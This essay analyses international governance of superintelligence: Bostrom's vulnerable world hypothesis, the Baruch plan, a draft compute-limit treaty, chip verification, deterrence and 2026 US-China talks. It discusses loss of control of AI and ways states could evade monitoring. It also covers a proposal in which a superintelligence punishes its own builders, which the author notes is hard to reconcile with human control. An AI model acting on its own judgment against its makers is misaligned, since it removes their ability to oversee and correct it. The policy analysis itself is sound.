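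Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* tries to address both dangers by proposing that an international project have a monopoly on developing AGI, by law or in practice, and be designed to make it harder for the leading country to become a dictatorship. The second condition matters because the country hosting the project could take it over even if there is no race.

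A bloodless takeover by one state might not count as devastation under Bostrom's definition, since it need not cause mass deaths or an economic collapse. He also mentions a version of the hypothesis that concerns existential catastrophe, which includes the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. If a superpower ended the threat of war by imposing a permanent tyranny, it would avoid devastation as Bostrom defines it, but the tyranny could still be an existential catastrophe.

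### A single point of failure

Bostrom himself raises the most serious objection, which is that political progress might end if a harmful ideology or special interest captured a world government, because the government could prevent anyone from trying an alternative. In a world of many states, people can see when another country's system works better, and some can move there.

If nobody could reverse a capture, even a small risk of one would add up over time. A 1 per cent risk per decade would amount to about 10 per cent over a century and 39 per cent over five centuries. The risk of a devastating war also accumulates when no institution prevents it, so a fair comparison has to include both.

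The institution's narrow mandate might not limit the damage, because an institution that can compel the United States or China to give up a decisive weapon can probably compel them to do other things too. The mandate would constrain it only to the extent that others could enforce it. Members could try to divide the institution's powers so that it could block a dangerous project but not command an army or develop AI of its own. That would make abuse harder, but it might also leave the institution too weak to stop a determined great power.

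### Entrenched tyranny

Better tools of social control could also help existing dictators protect themselves from rebellion. In an endnote, Bostrom considers rulers who might kill much of their own population to keep power or gain resources. Today this would usually provoke revolts and wreck the economy, but an AI police force and robot workers might prevent both. He thinks the same technologies would probably weaken the motive, since the ruler could stay in power without mass killing and could afford a high standard of living for everyone. This reasoning offers some reassurance about genocide, but people could still be denied political freedom.

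Bostrom responds to concerns about surveillance by proposing that several independent parties approve its use and that officials see only the information they need. He also suggests that a careful system built in calm times might prevent a worse one from being built in panic. This is plausible, but only if the people who control the system remain careful. He quotes a warning that surveillance equipment installed with good intentions would be difficult to dismantle.

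People could also use the size of the danger to justify almost anything. *Democratising Risk* describes a school of thought in which the enormous value of a technologically advanced future creates an overwhelming duty to prevent existential catastrophe, including through "exceptional actions". Bostrom's 2019 argument requires much weaker assumptions, because even someone who cares only about people alive today has reason to prevent a disaster that would kill more than a billion of them. But even with these smaller stakes, a government could be tempted to exaggerate the threat.

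### Hanson's doubts and the liberal alternative

In the blog post *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018), the economist Robin Hanson objects that Bostrom looks for new advantages of governance without looking equally hard for new disadvantages. He recalls the legal saying that "bad cases make bad law". Some extreme scenarios can support more governance and others less, he argues, and it is hard to weigh them against each other. He also worries that existing governments deal especially badly with extreme scenarios, citing the political response to fears about nanotechnology.

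This criticism is fair, but it is compatible with Bostrom's argument, because the disadvantages can outweigh a pro tanto reason. It is a stronger objection to anyone who recommends a policy based on his paper alone.

Hanson also says he has never seen data showing that small groups can do more damage than they used to. He quotes Anders Sandberg, who found no strong trend in the harm small actors can cause and calculated that an AK-47 and a nuclear weapon have similar lethality per dollar. This is evidence against a growing Type-1 danger, but it has little bearing on Type-2a, where the actors are states that can afford expensive weapons and large teams. According to Sandberg's figures, the lethality of individual weapons rose faster than exponentially up to the hydrogen bomb.

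A more basic difficulty is that a government may fail to prevent a disaster even when it can. Almost every country keeps wasteful farm subsidies because they benefit a small, politically active group, even though economists have criticized them for generations. A world authority might likewise ignore a dangerous AI project run by its most influential member. If Bostrom's supporters reply that such an authority wouldn't be "effective", they are using the word to include good judgement and honest leadership as well as power, which makes the institution even harder to create.

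Nielsen looks for a solution that would keep most of the benefits of a liberal society. He wants to redesign markets so that companies profit from developing protective technologies, and he suggests that an "AI danger tax" might make them pay for the risks they create. The tax could work in a country whose government can collect it. It would do little about a safe first strike, because nobody can tax the United States or China for threatening the other.

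### The view from international relations

The political scientist Nathan Sears reached a diagnosis similar to Bostrom's through a different argument. According to Gunitsky, Sears argued that man-made threats to humanity's existence, beginning with nuclear weapons, had made each state's survival increasingly dependent on what other states do, whether or not states realize it. He called this "survival interdependence." He proposed "existential security" as a goal alongside national security and the security of individuals, and thought that treating such threats as national security matters could make them worse.

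In the race for superintelligence, for example, a government thinking about national security may try to stay ahead of its rival, while one thinking about existential security would also ask whether its own project endangered everyone. Sears's idea gives states a reason to cooperate but does not solve the commitment problem, because two governments can know they depend on each other and still distrust each other. Hobson (2023), in *Existential security*, credits Sears with breaking new ground but notes that many researchers on existential risk assume security is attainable and good. People who expect to live under a global authority might reasonably ask whose security it would protect.

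*The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance* (2025) is more optimistic. It argues that several prominent theories of international relations predict that humanity will eventually unite under global institutions able to settle disputes and reduce competition between great powers. Such institutions would greatly reduce the risk of extinction. But the prediction applies only if humanity survives long enough to form them, so it gives no reason to expect them before superintelligence.

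Gunitsky thinks the best comparison for controlling AI is a civilian government's control of its army. The government needs a capable army to defend the country, but a capable army could also overthrow the government. Dictators who fear a coup often promote loyal officers over competent ones and divide the command, which makes the army safer for them but worse at fighting. Gunitsky concludes that control is never permanent and needs constant work.

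States would have the same problem with an international enforcer. If it was strong enough to stop a superpower, they would have to keep it from becoming a threat to them, and if they weakened it for their own safety, a superpower might defy it. They would therefore still have much to do after creating the institution.

### Bostrom's later proposal

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) suggests a much less centralized plan, in which one or more companies could develop AGI while people and institutions around the world own shares in them. The model includes protection against governments seizing the companies, better corporate governance, and a government framework for responsible development. It also allows for further international agreements "to whatever extent is desirable and feasible". *Open global investment comparisons and critique* explains that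 foreign governments could invest too, and that the companies would most likely be American.

Bostrom calls the open investment model "basically the status quo", or more exactly something that the status quo imperfectly resembles. He does not have great confidence in it but wants people to be able to compare it with other options, such as proposals based on the Manhattan Project, the European physics laboratory CERN and Intelsat, the organization through which many countries jointly ran communications satellites. He admits that open investment is very imperfect, but thinks it has advantages in inclusiveness, incentives and practicality, especially if AGI arrives soon. He also sees an advantage in its reliance on property rights, which, unlike a newly designed institution, have a long record in practice.

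The open investment proposal is a clear change of approach from the 2019 paper. In 2019 Bostrom looked for a power that could make states cooperate against their interests. Open investment is meant to change those interests, because a country that owned part of the leading company would gain from its success and have less reason to sabotage it. The proposal would leave the semi-anarchic default condition mostly in place. It is still consistent with the 2019 paper, in which Bostrom gave no overall verdict and suggested starting with partial solutions.

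Shared ownership might work well as long as the main question is who gets rich, but it is a much weaker protection against a safe first strike. Chinese investors might own a tenth of an American company, but their shares would be worthless if the US government took over the company's superintelligence, used it to disarm China and cancelled the shares. Property rights have a good record for ordinary companies, but no company has yet owned something that could overpower the state that enforces those rights.

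In June 2026, the US government ordered restrictions on foreign access to two of Anthropic's models. The order showed how quickly a government can override a company's commercial relationships on national security grounds, though it did not take anyone's shares. Foreign investors would have little protection against a larger intervention unless the United States had also accepted limits that other countries could check and enforce.

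## Could states agree on limits, check them and enforce them?

On 14 June 1946 the American delegate, Bernard Baruch, presented the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission with a US plan to put atomic energy under international control. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic energy, from uranium mines to the plants that make bomb fuel, and would inspect the rest. Countries that broke the rules would be punished, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto the punishment. The United States would stop making bombs and give up its existing ones only once the system of control was working.

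The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, soon proposed the opposite order, in which states would ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones before negotiating controls. The Soviet government feared that Baruch's plan would preserve the American monopoly, and it did not want to lose its veto or admit foreign inspectors. In December 1946 it declined to endorse the plan.

Under either order, one side would have taken most of the risk. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory and stopped its bomb programme while the United States still had bombs. If the United States had then backed out, the Soviet Union would have lost years of work and revealed where its factories were. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would have destroyed its bombs before it could check whether Soviet scientists were secretly building some.

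Smaller steps can reduce this kind of risk. Suppose a completed deal is worth 30 to a state, and the state loses 100 if it moves first and its rival does not follow. It should move first only if it thinks the rival is more than 77 per cent likely to follow. If the two sides split the deal into ten equal steps, and a rival that follows on the first step will follow on the rest, the state risks only 10 and the rival needs to be just over 25 per cent likely to follow. But some concessions cannot be split up or taken back. A government that has shown inspectors a secret site cannot make it secret again, and American physicists would still have known how to build a bomb.

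### Why inspection can be dangerous for the country that allows it

Arms races, like wars, raise the question of why the two sides don't make a deal, since both could save money by agreeing to build less. Coe and Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that the need for monitoring is the obstacle. A state has to reveal enough to prove that it is complying, but not so much that it becomes easier to attack. An inspector who confirms that a country has only 100 missiles may also learn where to aim at them.

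The problem comes down to two limits. Let *c* be the smallest share of its forces that a state must reveal for its rival to accept the deal, and *s* the largest share it can reveal without endangering itself. A deal is possible only if

c ≤ s

If a rival needs to see 60 per cent of a state's missile sites to check compliance, but revealing 40 per cent would endanger the state's deterrent, the two will not reach a deal, even if both would prefer to have fewer missiles.

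The Cold War fits this pattern. Soviet objections to on-site inspection delayed arms control for years, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). The agreements of the early 1970s relied instead on satellites, seismographs and ordinary intelligence. These methods could check only what was detectable from outside, but they did not require either side to admit the other's inspectors.

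Data centres are easier to find than mobile missile launchers. A launcher protects its owner only while it stays hidden, but a data centre can work in plain sight, and foreign governments probably already know where the biggest ones are. It is harder to check what a data centre is being used for. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines the dilemma states face when they want to restrict a technology's military uses without losing its civilian ones. The same chips can run a chatbot, search satellite images for missile launchers or train a more powerful model. To tell which, inspectors have to learn something about the computation itself, which could reveal a company's trade secrets or an army's plans.

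Better monitoring tools could lower *c* by letting states check one narrow question without revealing anything else. Politics may matter as much. According to the summary in New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* (2026), Vaynman argues that uncertainty caused by domestic change, such as a new leader or social unrest, can make arms control possible between enemies. If so, the best chance for an AI agreement might come suddenly, and governments would need to have the monitoring tools ready.

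### A treaty to halt development

MIRI's governance researchers have written a complete draft treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop progress towards superintelligence, perhaps for decades, until researchers know how to build it safely. Scher and colleagues mainly worry about losing control of superintelligence, but the halt would also keep any state from using it to disarm the others.

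#### The limits

The draft limits the amount of arithmetic that goes into training a model, measured in floating-point operations:

- Training with more than 10²⁴ operations is illegal.
- Training with between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list.
- Training with fewer than 10²² operations needs no permission.
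- Further training of models that already exist may use no more than 10²³ operations.

These limits are strict. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and by mid-2025 developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above the highest limit. People could keep using those models, because the draft restricts new training much more than the use of existing models.

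To enforce the limits, governments would have to know where the chips are. Scher and colleagues propose that any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility.

| Chips (H100 or equivalent) | Time to reach 10²² operations | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | When authorities would register such clusters |
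|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 2 minutes | About 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | About 3 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | Year 2 |

The timetable in the last column conflicts with the text of the treaty, which gives every country 120 days to find and declare all its clusters above the limit. The timetable is more believable, because officials can find a data centre with 100,000 chips from its size and power supply, but a few dozen chips could fit in an ordinary office.

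The draft also bans research that would make training much more efficient or violations harder to detect. Monitors would track new chips from the factory to the data centre. Concentrated production makes this easier, since TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced chips and ASML in the Netherlands makes all the machines needed to print them. However, China is building its own supply chain, so this concentration may not last.

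#### Who decides?

An Executive Council would run the treaty. Its first members would be the United States and China, and it could act only if both agreed. Inspectors would need the council's approval for any "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site, and the host country would then have 24 hours to let them in.

The consensus rule is the weakest part of the draft, because either power could block an inspection of its own territory or a finding that it had cheated. Scher and colleagues modelled these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that treaty an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the council's members vote to stop it. Baruch had insisted that no country should be able to veto its own punishment, and the Soviet Union rejected his plan partly for that reason. Scher and colleagues keep the veto because they think the agreement has to reflect the two countries'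 power. The two countries might sign such a treaty, but they couldn't rely on the council to enforce it.

To compensate, the treaty would let each country act alone. The United States and China would each run their own monitoring and receive all the information its technical staff collected. If a country found credible evidence that another was trying to build superintelligence, it would normally start with sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council. As a last resort, it could sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize the chips or bomb the data centre. It would have to state publicly what it was attacking and under what conditions it would stop, and it could not use the attack to take territory or overthrow a government. The other members would promise not to retaliate.

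A state's promise not to treat an attack on its data centres as aggression is believable if the state is small and every major power supports the attack. It is much less believable if the state is the United States or China, because a government that has just been attacked may not care what it once agreed to. If one of those two cheated on the limits, the main penalty would be that the other resumed racing to build advanced AI.

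#### Time to respond to a breakout

If a state broke out of the treaty, the others would have limited time to respond. By the estimates in the table, 100,000 H100s perform about 10²⁰ operations a second. They would need about 117 days to complete a run of 10²⁷ operations, a thousand times the legal maximum. If the state could combine ten such sites, the run would take only 12 days. Nobody knows how large a run would produce superintelligence, so these figures measure only how quickly a state could far exceed the limit.

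Scher and colleagues considered a safer alternative, dismantling the chips and the factories that make them. A cheating country might then need a decade or more to rebuild. They rejected this because chips have many harmless uses and because they believe monitoring can work. They also mention a compromise in which each side installs a permanent off-switch in the other's data centres. This would make breakout much harder, but a rival could misuse the switch, as it could the joint off-switches proposed for MAIM.

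A country could also leave openly, but it would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large clusters first. North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and later tested a bomb despite sanctions. A great power would be even harder to stop, so the duty to surrender or disable clusters would have little effect unless the other members were prepared to enforce it.

The United States and China might each think the treaty favoured the other. Scher and colleagues accept that the United States would give up its technological lead. But Chinese leaders could argue that the United States would keep its stronger existing models and China would lose the chance to overtake it. The Soviet Union similarly thought Baruch's plan would preserve the American nuclear monopoly.

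### A joint project to build it together

A halt leaves open who will eventually build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues suggest that one condition for lifting their restrictions could be an internationally monitored development project. States have shared expensive technology before, as at CERN, where every member state has one vote. Intelsat, which began in 1964, is a closer model for a project in which one country has most of the expertise.

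#### Ownership and voting

Intelsat's members owned shares, and their votes depended on how much they had invested. The United States started with about 61 per cent. Under the permanent rules that took effect in 1973, no member could cast more than 40 per cent of the votes on the governing board, so the United States, which had built most of the technology, could no longer decide everything alone.

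An AI project could copy this arrangement, but small changes to the voting rules would matter a great deal. Suppose the United States had 40 per cent of the votes, China 35 per cent and everyone else 25 per cent. If decisions needed a simple majority, the other members could side with either power and outvote its rival, whereas a two-thirds requirement would let the United States and China each block any decision.

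A deadlock among the members would stop the work if the project needed a vote to begin each new stage, but if it needed a vote to stop, work would continue while the members argued about whether it was safe. A cautious project would therefore require a new vote before every large training run, although this would also let one member hold up the work to extract concessions.

#### Security

To keep the host country from taking over the project, the members could put the data centres in countries too weak to use them alone, or fit the chips with locks that disable them unless several governments keep renewing their approval. Scher and colleagues mention both ideas as ways to discourage withdrawal from their treaty. These measures would also protect a joint project, as long as nobody could bypass the locks. But they would not stop American and Chinese researchers from going home after several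 years with much of the knowledge needed to start national projects.

It is also unclear whether China would join. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* considers an international agency made up of American allies more likely than one that includes China. A partnership of allies would be easier to set up and would reduce competition among them, but China might see it as a larger version of an American national project. The Soviet Union stayed out of the satellite network Intelsat and in 1971 helped to found a rival organization, Intersputnik. That split did little harm, but a similar split over AI would mean a race to build superintelligence.

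### How inspectors would check

A halt and a joint project both depend on states being able to tell whether anyone is secretly training a forbidden model. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the problem in two. Inspectors must confirm that a country's chips are doing the work it declares and that it has no undeclared chips. Their RAND working paper, which draws on interviews with 18 experts, deals with projects that use thousands of chips for several months.

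#### Locating chips and data centres

Governments would start with records of who has AI chips. Scher and colleagues suggest requiring owners to report their clusters of AI chips and comparing the reports with several years of sales records from chipmakers and distributors. Satellites could check the largest sites, which need large power lines and give off a great deal of heat. An H100 chip draws about 700 watts, so a site with 100,000 of them needs 70 megawatts before any cooling.

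A country might disguise a data centre as another business that uses a lot of electricity, such as an aluminium smelter. Scher and colleagues therefore suggest that inspectors might visit every smelter to check that nobody has secretly converted it.

Old chips are harder to trace than new ones. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Even 100,000 would be enough for a very large training run if someone could assemble them in one place unnoticed.

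#### Confirming what the chips are doing

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they can ask the operator to declare every job, then rerun a random sample of the work themselves on a separate computer that both sides trust. The sample can be small. If the operator has falsified 300 pieces of work and inspectors rerun 1 per cent of all pieces, they have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one that was falsified.

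This does not reveal work that the operator did not declare. Inspectors would also have to estimate the total computing the chips had done, for instance from their power use, and check that the declared jobs added up to that total. The estimate would have to be very precise. In 30 days, 10,000 H100s can perform about 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations, so an error of 4 per cent would be enough to hide a training run above the treaty's limit. With 100,000 chips, an error of 0.4 per cent would be enough.

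Baker and colleagues describe several ways to get better measurements. Devices on the cables between chips could copy some of the data and check it against the operator's declaration, or the chips could keep a secure log. But AI chips do not always give exactly the same result when they repeat a calculation, which makes honest work harder to distinguish from a forgery. An operator might also design code or data to get around the tests.

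A cruder method is to slow the connections between chips. With 2025 methods, training a model requires chips to exchange data much faster than running a finished one does, so slow cables would let a data centre run a chatbot but not train a new one. This safeguard would fail if researchers found a way to train well over slow connections, which is why Scher and colleagues want to ban research on such methods.

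The simplest thing to verify is that a chip is switched off. The draft treaty would require the shutdown of any chips that inspectors could not reliably monitor. Governments could therefore enforce a halt before better monitoring tools were ready, but this would badly hurt businesses that depended on those chips.

#### Inspecting without exposing secrets

In the 1990s the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied against inspections to verify compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared losing trade secrets. AI companies have at least as much to lose, since a thief could copy a trained model onto a few hard drives.

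The draft treaty would forbid inspectors from taking data out of a training site. Baker and colleagues hope to go further with a sealed device that reports only whether the work follows the rules. The hard part is deciding who builds the device, because one designed in the United States might spy on China and one designed in China might falsely report that everything was fine. Both sides would have to examine the hardware thoroughly before using it.

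Monitoring a data centre from outside is less intrusive. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates jointly monitored fences and gates as highly feasible in less than two years, since most data centres already have fences and cameras. The International Atomic Energy Agency operates more than 1,400 surveillance cameras. Cameras can show that nobody has added or removed chips, but not what the chips are calculating.

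#### Finding hidden facilities

A secret site has no declared work to check, so other states would depend mainly on spies, whistleblowers and interviews with people who might know about it. Baker and colleagues think these methods could be ready with relatively little preparation but are unsure how well they would work. The draft treaty would offer whistleblowers asylum and protect their families.

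A secret project is much more likely to be exposed if many people know about it. If each person had a 0.5 per cent chance of reporting it, independently of the others, a project with 500 people would have a 92 per cent chance of exposure, compared with only 22 per cent for a project with 50. As AI systems take over more of the research, a government will need fewer people to run a secret project, so whistleblowers will probably become less useful while the danger is growing.

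| Method | What it could show | Readiness in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites and power records | Sites with about 10,000 chips or more | Available |
| Jointly monitored fences and cameras | Whether anyone adds or removes chips | Less than two years |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | Hidden sites and false declarations | Available, but of uncertain reliability |
| Devices on cables and power sensors | Whether declared work matches actual work | Needs research and new equipment |
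| Security features inside chips | A detailed record of a chip's work | Some in use, but not yet secure enough against states |

The last two methods are the most important for an agreement that lets countries keep using their chips. Aarne and colleagues (2024) estimated that controls built into chips could be ready in two to five years. Scher and colleagues, who cite this estimate, thought late in 2025 that it would still take that long because they knew of no significant progress. Baker and colleagues expect that determined states could get around the technical methods until researchers have done much more work. States could reasonably agree now to declare their largest data centres, but relying on today's tools to verify a permanent limit on training would be very risky.

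### How efficiency gains wear down a limit

Even perfect monitoring would not keep a fixed limit effective, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same result with less computing. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the operations needed to reach a given level of ability fall to a third every year. If that continued, the number of operations needed after *t* years to match a model that takes 10²⁴ today would be

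10²⁴ / 3ᵗ

After about 4.2 years, it would take only 10²² FLOP, an amount the draft treaty would let anyone use without permission. Sixteen H100s could then do in a week what would take them two years today.

Regulators could lower the limits each year, but they would then have to monitor smaller groups of chips. A threshold of 16 H100s would have to fall to about five after one year and two after two years. After three years it would be less than a single chip, and inspectors might have to monitor home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt this would be possible and consider it morally undesirable.

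Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind most modern language models, cut the computing needed to reach a given level of performance by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to almost two years of average progress. A jump like that could leave a treaty that had been working well badly out of date within a month.

This is why the draft also restricts research. If the restrictions reduced the annual gain from a factor of 3 to a factor of 1.2, the hundredfold fall from 10²⁴ to 10²² would take about 25 years. The trend might slow anyway, because researchers test many ideas in large experiments that the treaty would forbid. But a ban on research is harder to verify than a limit on chips, since a few people can work out a better algorithm on ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues count about 5,000 technical staff at the leading AI companies, which they think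 is few enough to interview and track. That might work for well-known researchers, but it would miss people outside the field and AI systems that do research.

Limits would also be harder to verify if AI models could do AI research themselves. The draft mostly leaves people free to run existing models because, as of August 2025, Scher and colleagues did not think those models could do much to speed up the creation of superintelligence. Once a model can, limits on training will no longer be enough. Inspectors would also have to monitor what people ask models to do, which would be far more intrusive. If states wait for better verification tools, they will therefore have more to verify, because models will have become more capable.

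### What governments agreed in 2026

In 2026 the United States and China began to discuss the dangers of advanced AI, but they did not agree to limit its development. That September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called on AI companies to slow down. Even if every American company had agreed, any of them could have changed its mind, and China would have had no right to check whether they had slowed down.

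At about the same time, Chinese and US officials discussed AI during trade consultations, China Daily reported on 21 September (*Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). Days later, President Trump and President Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). They also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the name is misleading.

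It is unclear whether the dialogue had held a formal session of its own by then. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), published by the Russian state outlet Sputnik on 11 November, quoted the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying that the administration had "begun that important work". He expected the two sides to exchange advice on testing models before release and to warn each other promptly of serious incidents. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reported that, before leaving for China, he said they would advance the dialogue in Shenzhen. Trump and Xi met there on 19 November, so the two governments did discuss AI that month, though perhaps not in the separate exchange they had announced.

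After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. In the same interview, he said more narrowly that neither side would launch a "major military operation" without human involvement, as The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reported. The narrower version would not cover the many military decisions that fall short of a major operation. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, quoted Xi in more general terms about keeping AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Neither government can hold the other to an exact wording, because no written statement from the talks included the agreement, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* pointed out.

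The pledge could reduce the risk that a machine starts a war by mistake. It would do little to prevent a deliberate first strike, because a human would be making that decision. It also does not stop either country from building the AI that would make such a strike safe for the attacker.

The firmest limits that month were US rules that China never agreed to. On 16 November, three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in other countries. The rules bind the companies that sell or rent out the chips. Bessent also said that American laboratories had to keep their technological lead, and Trump said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence. Both statements make a negotiated halt look unlikely under this administration.

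Scher and colleagues expect an agreement to develop in stages, starting with joint declarations and better communication. The 2026 talks fit the beginning of that process. One of the next steps Scher and colleagues propose is for the United States and China to tell each other in advance about their largest training runs. Neither country would have to stop anything, and each could check some of the other's notices against intelligence it had already gathered from satellites and spies.

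## Do deterrence and global governance help or hinder each other?

Deterrence and agreements need many of the same things, such as knowledge of where AI chips are and a shared idea of which projects are too dangerous, so states could pursue both at once. For example, if the United States notified China of a large training run, China could use the notice to check American compliance with an agreement or to choose a target for sabotage. Whether threats make an agreement more likely depends largely on whether a state has to carry them out.

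### How threats could lead to an agreement

Hendrycks and Khoja call deterrence an "organic pathway toward cooperation". They doubt that states will hurry to build verification systems without a strong reason, and the threat of sabotage would give them one. The owner of a harmless project could avoid an attack by letting its rival see that it was harmless. Once each side had inspectors in the other's data centres, the two sides would have much of what they needed to verify compliance with a treaty.

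A builder might admit inspectors under a threat far too weak to make it give up its project. Let *a* be the chance of an attack if it keeps inspectors out, *b* the chance once they have found the project harmless, *L* the loss from an attack and *K* the cost of admitting them, including any lost secrets. The builder should let them in when

(a − b)L > K

Suppose a builder would lose 100 from an attack and 10 from inspection. If inspection cuts the chance of attack from 20 to 5 per cent, the builder's expected loss from attack falls by 15, more than the 10 it loses from inspection, so it accepts. A 20 per cent chance of attack is therefore enough here, whereas in the earlier example the chance of successful sabotage had to exceed 60 per cent before a builder would abandon its project. But a builder that expects sabotage whatever it does (b = a) has no reason to admit inspectors, so the rival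 must also promise restraint. A government that was in fact seeking dominance would refuse, because inspection would make an attack more likely.

States might also need deterrence after signing a treaty. Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to break treaties that have no threat of force behind them. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, likewise holds that an agreement probably requires credible deterrence, including military force in extreme cases. It accepts that leaders might be unwilling to use force, but argues that leaders worried enough to restrain their own AI projects would probably be worried enough to stop someone else's. That inference is shaky because bombing a nuclear power's data centre risks nuclear retaliation against the attacker's cities, which is a greater risk than falling behind after pausing a project.

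A country that catches another cheating on a pause could resume its own AI development, a milder punishment than an attack. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models such a pause between a leader and a follower that starts six months behind. The follower initially gets 81 per cent of its progress from the leader's advances. If it kept developing after the leader stopped, it would need 12 months to catch up, because there is less to copy as the gap closes. That would give the leader time to notice and respond.

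This window shrinks because both countries' computing power keeps growing during the pause. After two years, a cheating follower would need only 5.74 months to catch up. In Gan's example, deterring cheating becomes too expensive once the window falls below 6.89 months, which happens 18.9 months into the pause. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend the agreement to 31.8 months, while doubling it would rule out an agreement from the start.

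These figures rest on assumed payoffs, so the decimals mean little, but the underlying problem is real. Plan A, a proposal from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, includes a pause from 2035 to 2040. On Gan's figures, that pause would need much cheaper monitoring, more joint safety work or, presumably, a limit on new chips.

### How sabotage could prevent an agreement

An attack could end negotiations that the threat of one had started. *The Closing Window* warns that a direct conflict between the United States and China would make even basic diplomacy on AI infeasible, and could push both countries to develop more advanced systems. Secret sabotage might do similar damage once the victim discovered it, because the victim could reasonably suspect foreign inspectors of scouting for the next attack.

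Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think deterrence and cooperation might complement each other, since deterrence could provide time and cooperation could make better use of it. But they think too much hostility could undermine most cooperation, and they leave open whether states should pursue deterrence. One worry is that states locked in a standoff would train AI systems to police and resist their rivals, which might make them more inclined to seek power.

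Whether threats are worth the risk depends on how much time there is to reach an agreement. Suppose that without threats, each year brings a 5 per cent chance of an agreement and a 1 per cent chance of an attack that would make one impossible, and that threats raise these chances to 20 and 10 per cent.

| | Agreement, without threats | Agreement, with threats | Ruinous attack, without threats | Ruinous attack, with threats |
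|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within 5 years | 22 per cent | 55 per cent | 4 per cent | 28 per cent |
| Within 20 years | 59 per cent | 67 per cent | 12 per cent | 33 per cent |

With these invented numbers, threats are much easier to justify if superintelligence is a few years away than if it is decades away. Over 20 years, threats add little to the chance of an agreement but nearly triple the chance of a ruinous attack.

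A state could also try to earn its rivals' trust. Patell and Guest say that Hendrycks and Khoja overlook this option but admit that it would be hard, partly because of the commitment problem and partly because a later government might have different aims.

But a rival may not need complete reassurance. It may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States would gain one, or that the United States would use it to destroy other states. If the rival thinks each step has a 50 per cent chance, given that the earlier ones happen, it faces a 12.5 per cent risk that all three will happen. Signs of American restraint that halved the chance of the last step would cut the overall risk to about 6 per cent. This would be enough to prevent an attack if the rival would strike only when the risk was above 10 per cent.

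### A punishment that no state has to carry out

*Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks* (Manheim, 2026) proposes that people publicly agree that anyone who breaks an agreement on superintelligence should lose more than they gain. The superintelligence itself would enforce this, so states would not have to. If it shared human values, it would understand treachery, and it would probably have learned of the public agreement from its training data. It could then punish its builders or refuse to reward them.

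Suppose a cheat would gain *G* from an AI that ignored the agreement and lose *X* to one that enforced it. Cheating does not pay if the chance of enforcement is greater than

G / (G + X)

If the AI only withheld the gain from cheating (X = 0), even certain enforcement would leave the cheat no worse off. If the cheat also suffered a loss as large as the gain, a chance of enforcement above 50 per cent would deter cheating. If the loss were nine times the gain, a chance above 10 per cent would be enough. This supports Manheim's view that the punishment should be more than proportionate.

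Manheim accepts that a misaligned AI might not care about the agreement, but replies that this would make building one even more foolish. He says much the same of an AI loyal only to its makers, which he thinks nobody could trust. The reply is less convincing for a loyal AI, because a government that wanted to dominate its rivals would want an AI that obeyed it alone. Such an AI would probably know about the agreement, but its makers could train it to ignore the agreement. The proposal would therefore do least to deter a government that was confident it could control its AI.

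He claims only that the agreement would shift incentives at least slightly, not that it would be enough by itself. The agreement would not interfere with a treaty or with deterrence between states. But it would require people to accept an AI that could punish its own makers, which is hard to reconcile with efforts to keep AI under human control.

### Where the measures conflict

Better security against theft would make sabotage a weaker deterrent. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, recommends that the United States commit to specific responses, such as economic sanctions, if another state steals model weights (the files that contain a trained model) or attacks AI infrastructure. This makes sense for protecting companies, but MAIM relies on rivals being able to spy on and disrupt a project.

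Hendrycks and colleagues write that one undisclosed flaw in Slack or the iPhone would be enough to spy on AI projects at most companies. They also warn that trying to keep out a superpower would make sabotage more likely.

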